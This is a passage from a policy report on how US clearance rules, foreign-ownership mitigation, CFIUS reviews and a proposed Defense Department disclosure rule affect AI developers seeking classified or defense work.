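| Cluster running a copy of a model | Possible with system authorization | Possible for Secret work; harder for proscribed information or a link to a Secret government network |
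| Cluster holding the main weights | Legally possible if the contract covers them, but it would exclude much of the staff | The same, and the foreign parent would lose access to its own model |

A proxy agreement would remove the need for a national interest determination, but the owner would still have to keep its offices elsewhere.

A company under unmitigated foreign influence normally cannot use any of these arrangements. The ban on companies controlled by foreign governments would also normally rule out a SCIF for a Defense or Energy Department contract.

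A company that is allowed to build a SCIF may not use it enough to justify the cost. If the California developer built a $400,000 SCIF so that its five security employees could read a few intelligence reports a month, it would spend $80,000 per reader, plus the cost of guards and maintenance. It would do better to look for a room that someone else has already built. The Pentagon is also planning a network of mobile SCIFs for companies, though Holland & Knight (2026) noted in September that it was unclear whether companies would have to pay to use them.

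## Ways to do classified work without clearing the whole company

An AI developer can sell to classified customers, or learn some of what the government knows about hackers, without a facility clearance for the whole company. The easiest way to sell is to let a cleared cloud provider or defense contractor run the model. A developer that only wants threat reports may do better with briefings for individual employees or a Homeland Security program. A cleared subsidiary can do more, but the parent's foreign investors still count as the subsidiary's indirect owners.

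| Route | What it permits | Who must be cleared | What foreign ownership still blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared subsidiary, with the parent excluded | Classified contracts, including further training on classified data | The subsidiary, its key managers and the staff who do the work | The subsidiary's clearance, until it mitigates any foreign power that reaches it through the parent |
| Model in a cleared partner's system | Government use of the model, without the developer seeing anything classified | The partner and its staff | Nothing under the clearance rules, though an agency can reject the supplier |
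| Access for individuals | Briefings and advice | Each individual, or whoever the agency decides to admit | Possibly the individual's access, if they have close ties to a foreign investor |
| Homeland Security program | Access to classified cyber threat reports, without storing them | The employees who take part | Reports that the government can't release to the foreign investor's country, if the company is under FOCI |

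### A cleared subsidiary with an excluded parent

DCSA normally has to clear a parent company before it can clear a subsidiary. But if the subsidiary will do all the classified work, Section 2004.32 of the Code of Federal Regulations allows DCSA to formally exclude the parent from classified information instead of clearing the parent. Section 117.9(j) also allows this, because it requires a clearance for the parent only if DCSA decides one is necessary.

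To do classified work without clearing the whole company, the developer has to set up a separate legal company. It can't use a team or a branch office instead, because under the eCFR, a company's home office needs a clearance at least as high as that of any of its branches.

DCSA's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2021) includes model resolutions for excluding a parent. According to DCSA's *Mitigation Process*, the US parents of a cleared company must go through the exclusion process if the company has no FOCI, or if it mitigates its FOCI with a board resolution or a security control agreement. The parents must also submit their governance documents. A company negotiating a special security agreement, proxy agreement or voting trust doesn't have to put its parents through this process, presumably because those agreements already separate it from them.

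The main benefit of using a subsidiary is that the parent's executives don't need clearances. Suppose the California developer's chief executive is a Canadian citizen, which would prevent the developer from getting an ordinary clearance. The developer could put an American in charge of a subsidiary while the Canadian continued to run the parent. But the Canadian is also a foreign interest, and whoever controls the parent can usually replace the subsidiary's board. DCSA would probably want to limit that power even if all the shareholders were American.

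The foreign ownership review covers every level of ownership, so it includes the parent's investors even if the parent is excluded from access to classified information. A foreign fund that owns 12% of the parent indirectly owns 12% of a wholly owned subsidiary. Even with the exclusion in place, the fund could press the parent to cut the subsidiary's budget.

A joint venture with an American defense contractor would reduce the fund's indirect stake. If the developer owned 40% of the venture, the fund's indirect share would fall to 4.8%, just below the reporting threshold on the SF 328. But if the fund controlled the developer, the venture would have to report the developer's whole 40%. DCSA can't clear a venture that exists only as a contract between two companies, so the venture must be a legal entity, and it must have its own security officials.

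A subsidiary is more useful to a developer under foreign control because the mitigation agreement can apply to the subsidiary alone. Proxy holders might then run a company of 60 people instead of a laboratory with thousands of employees, and the foreign owner could keep its seats on the parent's board.

### Whether the subsidiary could work independently

A subsidiary could probably run and adapt its parent's models without much help. Its cleared engineers would install each new version on a classified system and train it further if the contract required that. Nothing classified would have to go back to the parent.

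Fixing the model would be harder. If it kept misreading a certain type of classified radar report, the parent's engineers might recognize the cause, but they couldn't look at the report, because a parent and subsidiary may share classified information only if both are cleared for it. To get the engineers' help, the subsidiary would have to reproduce the fault with an invented report that revealed nothing classified. Otherwise, it would have to solve the problem alone.

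The parent couldn't lend its engineers to the subsidiary as consultants, even if they held personal clearances. Contractors can use outside consultants for classified work, but the Code of Federal Regulations defines a consultant as an individual whom the contractor pays directly, which excludes an engineer on the parent's payroll. The subsidiary would probably have to hire the engineers, and the researchers who know a model best may be the least willing to leave the parent's work on the next one.

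The subsidiary's senior manager must also have real authority. The rules in eCFR require this official to remain accountable for the company's management and operations, and forbid delegating that accountability to a subordinate. If the parent decided which engineers the subsidiary could hire, what they earned and when the subsidiary received each model, DCSA could reasonably question whether the manager was in charge. A long-term license and a guaranteed budget would make the manager's authority more convincing.

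In 2022, Google created a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, to serve government customers. This shows that a large technology company can separate its government business, but it does not show that DCSA has excluded the parent company.

A subsidiary is a poor way to get threat intelligence, because the model weights that need protection are at the parent. If the subsidiary's staff read that hackers planned to use a particular contractor's laptop, they couldn't warn the parent's security team unless the government approved an unclassified version of the warning. Under the rules, a cleared company's senior manager is supposed to make decisions based on classified threat reports, but the subsidiary's manager can make them only for the subsidiary.

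### Supplying a model to a cleared partner

A developer can also license its model to a cleared company that installs it on a classified system. The developer supplies unclassified weights and instructions, and that company's cleared staff do all the work on the classified system. Because the developer never has access to classified information, neither it nor its investors have to go through the facility clearance process.

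An uncleared developer must be a supplier to the cleared company, which must hold the classified contract. A prime contractor needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if only the subcontractors will see classified information. An uncleared developer therefore can't win a classified contract and pass all the classified work to a cleared partner.

This route has two main drawbacks. The developer has to trust the partner with a copy of the weights, although this adds little risk if the partner already hosts the model for commercial customers. The developer also can't see how people use the model, because their questions and the model's answers may be classified. A developer that prohibits certain uses would have to rely on the partner or the agency to report violations.

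The agency depends on the developer too. A foreign owner with enough power could make the developer withhold updates or tamper with a new version, and the clearance process would not catch this because it would not review the developer. The agency would have to check the developer separately. If the developer were a foreign company, the partner would also have to report the license on its own SF 328.

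### How leading models reached classified networks

The leading developers first relied largely on cloud providers and defense contractors, with Google as the main exception. According to announcements by the companies:

- **Anthropic's** Claude models became available to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon's cloud in November 2024. They ran in a Palantir system that the Pentagon had approved for data up to Secret. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, and said that agencies were already using them in classified environments.
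- **OpenAI's** models reached classified users through Microsoft, which said in April 2025 that its government cloud could offer them at every classification level. In February 2026, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It said that the models would run only in the cloud, and that cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers would be involved.
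- **Google** has its own classified cloud. In April 2025, it said that its Gemini models were available on an isolated system authorized for Secret and Top Secret data.
- **xAI** promised government customers in July 2025 that it would provide cleared engineers and soon offer models in classified environments. In February 2026, Axios reported that xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems.

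OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not appear to have announced facility clearances of their own. That doesn't prove they lack them, because section 117.9 prohibits contractors from using their clearances for advertising or promotion, although it allows them to advertise jobs that require a personal clearance.

The statements about cleared engineers suggest that OpenAI and xAI either have company clearances or expected to get them, since personal clearances alone normally aren't enough for contract work, though an agency could have arranged the engineers' access another way. Google Public Sector almost certainly has a clearance, because Google could hardly operate a Top Secret cloud without one. SpaceX, xAI's owner, presumably has one for its military launches.

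A defense contract alone is weak evidence that a company has a clearance. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each, but a company can begin work under such an award with unclassified projects.

A developer can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its owners. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company demanded assurances that the military would not use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

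Working through a partner might not protect a developer in such a dispute. The June 2026 White House memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, including contracts where those companies are only subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, for example to keep sharing threat intelligence.

### Government premises and access for individuals

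Moving contract work to a government building removes the need for storage approval, but the company still needs a clearance. Agencies can also give individuals access outside the contractor program, which is more useful for briefings and advice. According to a government notice on omb.report, Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors clearances for infrastructure experts from private companies who do not work for another federal agency or have a contract with one, and these experts are not paid for their time.

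*6 U.S.C. § 662* (2014) requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to make the application process for such clearances available to representatives of critical infrastructure owners and operators, certain industry groups and "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate". The Secretary could therefore let an AI developer's security chief apply without first deciding whether the developer counts as critical infrastructure. The applicant would still have to pass an investigation and show a need for the information.

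The government doesn't have to review the developer's investors before it clears an individual this way, but the individual's own foreign ties matter. Just Security lists foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability among the factors in the government's guidelines for personal clearances. A security chief who also advised the developer's Gulf investor, or owed it money, might have trouble getting a clearance.

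Hiring former intelligence officers doesn't automatically solve the problem either, because their old jobs don't give them continuing access to classified reports. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes AI companies recruiting people from US intelligence, reportedly including a hire by OpenAI from the CIA. These recruits know how foreign spies work and whom to call in the government.

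Individual access can also support work on a government computer. In January 2025, OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It also said its researchers with security clearances would advise on work related to nuclear security. The laboratory provides the building and the computer, so OpenAI doesn't need its own classified room. Whether OpenAI needs a company clearance depends on how the Energy Department arranged the researchers' access.

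The White House memorandum could give individuals more ways to do classified work. It directs agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, and orders work to begin on a reserve of outside experts who can help with national security problems. An engineer from an AI developer might see classified material while working for the government, but could not share it with the developer afterward.

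### The Homeland Security program

The Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program lets Homeland Security share classified cybersecurity information with employees of companies that own or operate critical infrastructure. It suits a developer that only wants to read threat reports, because it is open only to companies that:

- do not need to store classified information;
- have no other contract or agreement that already requires access to it; and
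- do not already have a facility clearance.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP* (2020), the Department of Homeland Security oversees security and takes on responsibilities similar to those of a company's security officer. The company must still name a security contact who is eligible for access to classified information, and a senior executive must sign an agreement with the department.

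A company under FOCI can join, but section 2004.34(e) does not excuse it from mitigation. The Secretary of Homeland Security must propose suitable measures to the other cognizant security agencies and make sure that the information to be shared:

- is authorized for release to the country involved;
- contains no nuclear information classified under the Atomic Energy Act; and
- does not interfere with the company's ability to follow other agencies' rules, such as those on arms exports.

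If the agencies agree that the measures are sufficient, Homeland Security can sign the agreement. If any of them objects, the Secretary can ask the President's national security adviser to decide.

The requirement that reports be releasable to the investor's country could exclude the most useful ones. Suppose a fund from the United Arab Emirates has a board seat that puts the California developer under FOCI. Homeland Security has a report on Chinese hackers who are trying to steal model weights, but the government has authorized its release only to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The developer couldn't receive it through the program. If the hackers worked for the Emirates, the government would have even more reason to withhold the report.

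A developer would be in an even weaker position if investors from more than one country had power over it. The rule refers to "the country involved", but officials would presumably require permission to release the information to each country.

These limits apply only to companies under FOCI. If a fund owns 1% of the developer's shares and has no special rights, Homeland Security may find that the developer is not under FOCI. The developer could then join on the same terms as an American-owned power company.

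### Whether AI developers count as critical infrastructure

The regulation defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It refers to a 2013 presidential directive for the list of sectors, which includes information technology but not AI as a separate sector.

A developer that operates its own data centers has a reasonable case, particularly if hospitals, banks or government agencies depend on its models. A small company that trains models on rented computers has a weaker one.

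The definition concerns the incapacitation or destruction of a system, so it might be a poor fit for even a leading developer's main worry, the theft of its model weights. If hackers copied the weights, the developer would still have them, and its customers might notice nothing. The developer should therefore base its application mainly on what would happen if an attack shut down its service, although the same threat reports might also help it prevent theft.

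The three entry conditions could also exclude developers that have moved further into classified work. If OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon requires OpenAI itself to have access to classified information, OpenAI can't use the program. A developer that only supplies its model to a cleared partner could still qualify.

A developer might combine two routes, with a cleared subsidiary for classified contracts and an uncleared parent in the Homeland Security program. The regulations apply to the legal entity that receives classified information, so they don't clearly rule this out. But DCSA would bar the parent from the subsidiary's classified information, and the government would have to be confident that the parent could keep the two sets of information apart. The developer should ask both agencies before it sets up the subsidiary.

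### Proposals for cleared teams and closer partnerships

Of several recent proposals to bring AI developers closer to the intelligence agencies, the White House memorandum has the most legal force. Its planned partnerships can include technical support similar to what defense contractors receive and joint security research that companies could not do alone. It also calls for high-security facilities for advanced AI computing, which could let a developer's model run on classified data without the developer building a classified site.

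The memorandum's published text does not mention facility clearances or foreign investors, so agencies have to decide how to partner with a company whose board includes a foreign investor's representative. They could brief a few named employees, but those employees would need instructions not to tell the board what they had learned. If the work required dozens of engineers, the agencies would probably have to clear the company or a subsidiary.

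A partnership suggested in *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, might avoid much of this difficulty. The paper recommends that the National Security Agency extend its existing industry partnerships to AI developers and to the data centers that hold their weights. Companies could volunteer to receive help detecting and analyzing threats. If the agency removed secret sources and methods from its warnings, everyone on a developer's security team could use the warnings, regardless of citizenship. The warnings would contain less detail, but the team could still enter a suspicious internet address from a warning directly into the company's network defenses.

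The government could also give a developer its conclusions without the evidence. Just Security recommends this for vetting foreign employees. The government would keep the counterintelligence information and tell the developer only whether to give someone access. This would help because a California law lets job candidates request a copy of some background reports, which makes companies reluctant to commission checks for foreign influence. The proposal concerns employees, but officials could warn a developer about an investor in a similar way.

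*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. That argument supports sharing more intelligence with developers even when they have no classified contract. But the government would still have to decide who at each company could see the intelligence, and whether a foreign investor had the power to replace them.

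## Controls on foreign investors when the work is unclassified

Mitigation agreements keep foreign investors from accessing classified information or interfering with classified work. They do much less to protect a developer's own model weights and training methods, which are normally unclassified. CFIUS can restrict what some foreign investors learn or control. The Department of Defense has also proposed extending foreign ownership reviews to many unclassified contracts, but would exempt most purchases of commercial AI models.

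| | Clearance review | CFIUS review | Proposed defense rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | An agency or cleared contractor sponsors the company | A foreign investment that brings control or certain rights | A defense contract or subcontract above $5 million, with exceptions |
| What it protects | Classified information and classified work | National security in general | Sensitive data, systems and processes, and the work under the contract |
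| Who decides | Usually DCSA | The committee, or the President | The office that needs the work, with advice from DCSA |
| Time limit | None for the decision | Up to 120 days for a full case | 25 working days for DCSA's assessment |

### Why model weights are normally unclassified

The government normally can't classify a leading model's weights, because it doesn't own or control them and nobody produced them for it. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification sets two other conditions, which the weights might well meet. The information must concern a listed subject, such as military plans, intelligence methods or technology related to national security, and a leak must be likely to cause identifiable damage.

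The contractor rulebook applies a similar ownership test to anything a cleared company develops on its own. The government can classify such work only if it incorporates classified information the company had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. A developer's model weights could therefore become classified if the model were trained further on secret reports, or if an agency paid for a custom model and took rights in it. The commercial version would stay unclassified.

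Nuclear weapons information is an exception, because under the Atomic Energy Act a weapon design can be Restricted Data even if a private person worked it out without government help. If a model could produce a workable design, it would be hard to say whether its answers, and possibly its weights, were Restricted Data.

Suppose the California developer has a Top Secret clearance and a board resolution covering a foreign state fund that owns 3% of its shares. The fund asks for a memo explaining how the developer trained its newest model. The memo contains nothing classified, so the chief executive could send it without breaking the resolution. An engineer who told the fund about a classified use of the model would commit a security violation, but one who disclosed the training method might not.

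Export controls are the most likely reason the developer would have to refuse. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export even if the meeting takes place in San Francisco. But the controls on AI models have changed repeatedly. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, and that May it said it would rescind it. Its June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models lasted 18 days. When no such control applies, the main barrier may be the developer's desire to keep its methods secret, which is weaker if the fund is about to invest another $5 billion.

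### What CFIUS can review

CFIUS, an interagency committee chaired by the Treasury Department, reviews investments that give a foreign person control of a US business. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as selling the company's main assets or appointing its senior managers. As in the FOCI test, the power counts even if the investor never uses it, and no fixed percentage of shares determines control.

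CFIUS can also review smaller investments in businesses that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It has this authority if the investor gets any of the following:

- access to material nonpublic technical information;
- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director; or
- a role in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares.

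The first of these is defined narrowly. It covers information needed to develop or produce a critical technology, or about how critical infrastructure is designed or run. Critical technologies are mostly items already under export controls. Suppose the developer's models are not under export controls, and the developer comes under CFIUS only because it holds millions of users' health or financial data. Briefing the fund on its training methods would then not give CFIUS a reason to review the investment, but letting the fund send an observer to board meetings would.

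A passive 3% stake with no such rights is normally outside CFIUS's authority. Noncontrolling investments by some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are also exempt from review.

Most filings are voluntary. One exception is when a foreign government owns at least 49% of an investor acquiring at least 25% of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses. The known state fund stakes in leading AI developers appear to be far smaller. Companies sometimes file anyway, because CFIUS can investigate a completed deal years later and the President can order the investor to sell.

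If CFIUS finds a risk, it can approve the investment on the condition that the parties sign a mitigation agreement. The agreement can forbid the investor from receiving even unclassified source code, weights or research results, which a standard board resolution doesn't do. CFIUS can also require a government-approved security officer or an outside auditor.

The White House may be reluctant to use such agreements for long-term restrictions. In its February 2025 investment policy, it told agencies to favor specific actions that companies can complete within a set time, rather than open-ended obligations. A permanent ban on showing model weights to an investor would not fit that policy well.

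### Two reviews on separate clocks

A full CFIUS case starts with a review of up to 45 days, which can lead to an investigation of up to 45 more. The committee can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and the President then has 15 days to decide. The whole process can take up to 120 days from the day CFIUS accepts the filing, though parties sometimes withdraw and file again. DCSA has no comparable deadline for its decision.

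Suppose a Japanese group buys 11% of a cleared developer and gets a board seat. CFIUS could approve the purchase in under four months while DCSA is still negotiating a security control agreement. The group would own the shares, but the developer's clearance would still be at risk.

Under the contractor rulebook, the parties should give DCSA a plan to mitigate the foreign influence while CFIUS considers the deal. If they can't agree with DCSA on the main terms, DCSA can recommend a full CFIUS investigation, so a developer that puts off talking to DCSA may delay both reviews. CFIUS's role normally ends once it approves an investment, apart from enforcing any agreement, but DCSA keeps reviewing the company for as long as the company holds a clearance.

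### Cerebras and G42

Cerebras, a California AI chip maker, went through a CFIUS review over an investment from G42, an Emirati AI company. According to the prospectus Cerebras filed in September 2024, G42 had agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras stock. G42 also accounted for 83% of Cerebras's revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024.

The two companies first notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares. They then changed the deal to nonvoting shares and asked to withdraw the notice, arguing that the committee had no authority over the new version. Cerebras did not announce that CFIUS had cleared the investment until March 31, 2025, six months after the prospectus.

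Making the shares nonvoting did not reduce G42's power as a customer. In a FOCI review, Cerebras would have had to report on the SF 328 how much of its revenue came from G42. CFIUS can consider a customer relationship when it reviews an investment, but if G42 had only bought computers, CFIUS would ordinarily have had no investment to review.

### The proposed rule for unclassified defense contracts

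In 2019, Congress directed the Department of Defense to also examine the owners of companies doing unclassified work. Section 847 of that year's defense authorization act, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Modernization of acquisition processes to ensure integrity of industrial base*, requires contractors and subcontractors with contracts above $5 million to tell DCSA who their beneficial owners are and whether they are under FOCI. A beneficial owner is broadly anyone with the power to vote or sell the shares, even if the shares are registered in someone else's name. The section does not change CFIUS's powers.

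A later law gave the Department of Defense until July 1, 2021, to revise its rules. The department issued internal procedures, *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2024), almost three years after that deadline. The proposed contract rule appeared in the Federal Register on May 7, 2026.

The rule was still a proposal on July 21, 2026, according to Butzel's *Analyzing DoD's Proposal to Require Extensive FOCI Disclosures and Mitigation Measures* (2026). Law firms expected a final version by the end of the year. DoD does not appear to have issued one by early December, but a developer should check before bidding.

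Together, the proposal and the 2024 instruction would work as follows:

1. Before bidding, the company submits an SF 328 and contact details for its beneficial owners through DCSA's online system.
2. The defense office considering the bid asks DCSA for a review. DCSA has 25 working days to send its assessment. It can reuse a review from the previous 12 months if the ownership hasn't changed.
3. The office that needs the work decides whether the company's ownership poses a risk and whether the company can reduce it. If it can't, the office may not award the contract.
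4. The company agrees to any required measures when it receives the contract and puts them in place within 90 calendar days.
5. If a later change may put the company under FOCI, it must report the new owner within three business days. If DCSA then identifies a risk, the company has 10 business days to start carrying out DCSA's recommendations.

A contracting officer could not award, modify or extend a covered contract unless DCSA's system listed the company as "eligible". A developer could therefore lose an extension of existing work because of a new investor.

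The 2024 instruction gives two deadlines for mitigation. Under one paragraph, the measures should be in place within 90 calendar days of the award, while another gives DCSA 90 working days to finalize them with the company. Ninety working days is about 126 calendar days, so a company could miss its deadline even if DCSA met its own.

The proposal also doesn't specify what measures officials could demand. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) says that companies doing unclassified work may need outside directors or proxy holders. Latham & Watkins' *DOD Proposes Rule Requiring Ownership and Control Disclosures for Most Awards* (2026) predicts lighter alternatives in less sensitive cases. It suggests that board resolutions, independent US directors, cybersecurity plans and annual audits may be appropriate even for a wholly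 foreign-owned company.

Officials would also judge the risk contract by contract, unlike in the clearance system. A developer might satisfy the Navy and then face new demands from the Army, even if its shareholders hadn't changed. Latham & Watkins points out that officials could choose not to require mitigation.

### Whether the rule would protect model weights

The proposed test for a company without a clearance is whether a foreign interest has power that could endanger national security, compromise "sensitive data, systems, or processes", or harm the company's performance of the contract. This is much broader than access to classified information. Covington notes that the proposal doesn't define which data, systems or processes are sensitive. Section 847 gives personal information, cybersecurity and national security systems as examples.

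A model that helps defend a military network would probably count as part of a sensitive system. Officials could then object to an investor with access to its weights, because someone who can study the weights may be able to find inputs that make the model fail. They would have less reason to object if the developer sold the department an office assistant and kept its unreleased research models on separate computers, because the review is tied to a contract and the research models may be unrelated to it.

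The broader test would not apply to a company that holds a facility clearance or is getting one. Under the proposed clause, that company would instead face the existing FOCI test, which concerns classified information and classified work. So a cleared developer might not be under FOCI if its investor can see only unclassified training methods. Officials could perhaps treat the investor as a separate "beneficial ownership" risk, which the proposal mentions but does not explain. If the department wants to protect unclassified technology at cleared companies, it should apply the broader test to them too.

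### The exemption for commercial products and services

Leading AI developers sell largely the same models to banks, software companies and the military. Those models would often qualify as commercial products or services, which section 847 exempts unless a senior defense official decides that a particular contract involves a national security risk or could compromise sensitive data, systems or processes. A model heavily customized for intelligence analysts would be less likely to qualify for the exemption than an ordinary subscription.

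The proposal identifies the official who could lift the exemption only by a placeholder, "designated senior DoD official." The 2024 instruction partly fills this gap by directing the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment to delegate the decision to the heads of the department's components, such as the military services and defense agencies. It also refers to an official whom each head designates. Unless the final rule changes this, different components could treat the same model differently.

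The department's reasoning in the Federal Register suggests that it may lift the exemption fairly often for AI. It argues that the risk comes from who owns the company and not necessarily from what the company sells. By that argument, a model's public availability is weak evidence about whether its developer's investors are a problem. An official might still decide that a small pilot project that uses no sensitive data doesn't justify a full review.

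The rule could also affect developers that avoid the clearance process by supplying a model to a cleared partner. If the license were a covered subcontract worth more than $5 million, the partner would have to make sure the developer had an eligible status before signing. The developer would then have to disclose its investors even though its staff would never see classified information.

### Agreements outside ordinary procurement

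The Pentagon often buys new technology through "other transactions", agreements that avoid many ordinary procurement rules so that the department can work quickly with companies that don't usually sell to it. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award was one of these.

Congress wanted section 847 to cover other transactions. It told the Secretary of Defense to apply the section's requirements to research, development and procurement "established through any means", and specifically mentioned the department's general research authority, which includes such transactions.

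The proposed rule doesn't clearly carry this out, because it would amend the department's procurement regulations, which generally don't govern other transactions. The 2024 instruction goes further and applies to grants, cooperative agreements and other nonprocurement transactions for defense research worth more than $5 million. It is uncertain whether that includes an agreement to build a prototype for military use. The department could settle the matter by writing the disclosure requirements into each agreement or by issuing separate rules.

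Some early commenters opposed including other transactions. According to Squire Patton Boggs, they argued that waiting for an eligible status would defeat the purpose of a process designed for speed. That complaint is fair when a three-month experiment needs a five-week review. But excluding all other transactions could let several of the largest AI awards escape review, and the companies receiving those awards are among those with the most foreign capital.

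### How many companies the rule would affect

The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, 57% of them small businesses. It started with 3,774, the average number of companies that won awards above $5 million in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, excluding purely commercial purchases. It then assumed two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each company:

3,774 × 2 × 5 = 37,740.

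The department's calculation doesn't quite match its description. Two bidders per award would make 7,548 bidders, and five subcontractors for each winner would add 18,870, for a total of 26,418. The formula instead counts five subcontractors for every bidder, including the losers, and leaves out the bidders themselves.

Many of those subcontractors would also fall below the $5 million threshold, since the winner of a $6 million contract can't give five companies more than $5 million each. But the estimate leaves out every purely commercial contract, because the department doesn't know how often officials will lift the exemption. The true number could be well above or below 37,740.

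### Objections about capacity and timing

DCSA now handles about 2,000 foreign ownership cases a year, according to Latham & Watkins, and expects about 41,000 once the new reviews begin. Many of the new cases should be easy because plenty of small American contractors have no foreign owners, but a case involving an AI developer with a dozen investment funds among its shareholders would not be.

DCSA's *National Defense Authorization Act, Section 847* states that the agency has the resources it needs and is ready to start. GAO reported that DCSA added 42 people at headquarters in fiscal 2025, partly to prepare for this work. That number looks small next to a twentyfold increase in cases, unless software can handle most of the simple ones.

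The new rule would depend on DCSA finishing a review in five weeks, which is just as doubtful. DCSA's goal for cleared companies is 120 days, and early commenters quoted by Squire Patton Boggs said its reviews often take 40 weeks or more. The proposed rule itself doesn't include the 25-day limit, so Covington questions what a bidder could do if DCSA took longer.

CODSIA (2026), a council of eight trade associations whose members include software and defense companies, supported the rule's goal but asked for major changes. It wanted the department to pilot the system and publish expected review times before enforcing the rule widely. It warned that a contract could lapse if an overloaded DCSA failed to confirm a company's status before an extension was due. It also said 10 business days was too short to start a credible mitigation plan, because a company may need the consent of its board,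 investors and lenders.

Public companies, which now include Anthropic, can't identify every foreign owner. CODSIA asked the department to state that scattered, passive foreign shareholdings do not by themselves create an unacceptable risk. It also wanted SF 328s to go only to DCSA, because some agencies had asked bidders for them directly. Section 847 already bars the department from making the disclosures public but lets other government agencies see them.

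Before these comments arrived, the department had argued that foreign adversaries have used their ownership of and influence over uncleared contractors to get sensitive information and technology, and that officials can't deal with owners they don't know about. It described no particular cases. It estimated that bidders would need only 10 minutes to verify their disclosures before each offer, at a total cost of $168,534 a year. Its analysis left out the cost of mitigation.

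Ten minutes may be enough for a family-owned machine shop, but a developer whose lawyers must check whether any fund has changed its investors since the last filing needs far longer. The department is still right that it needs the information, because a company's foreign ties can endanger unclassified work too.

CODSIA proposed that contracts go ahead if the company has filed on time and DCSA hasn't found a risk that can't be mitigated. That would be sensible for extending an existing contract. For a new AI contract involving sensitive data, it could give a company access to the data before anyone had examined its owners. The department could instead let the company start on work that doesn't require the data, and withhold the data until DCSA finishes its review.
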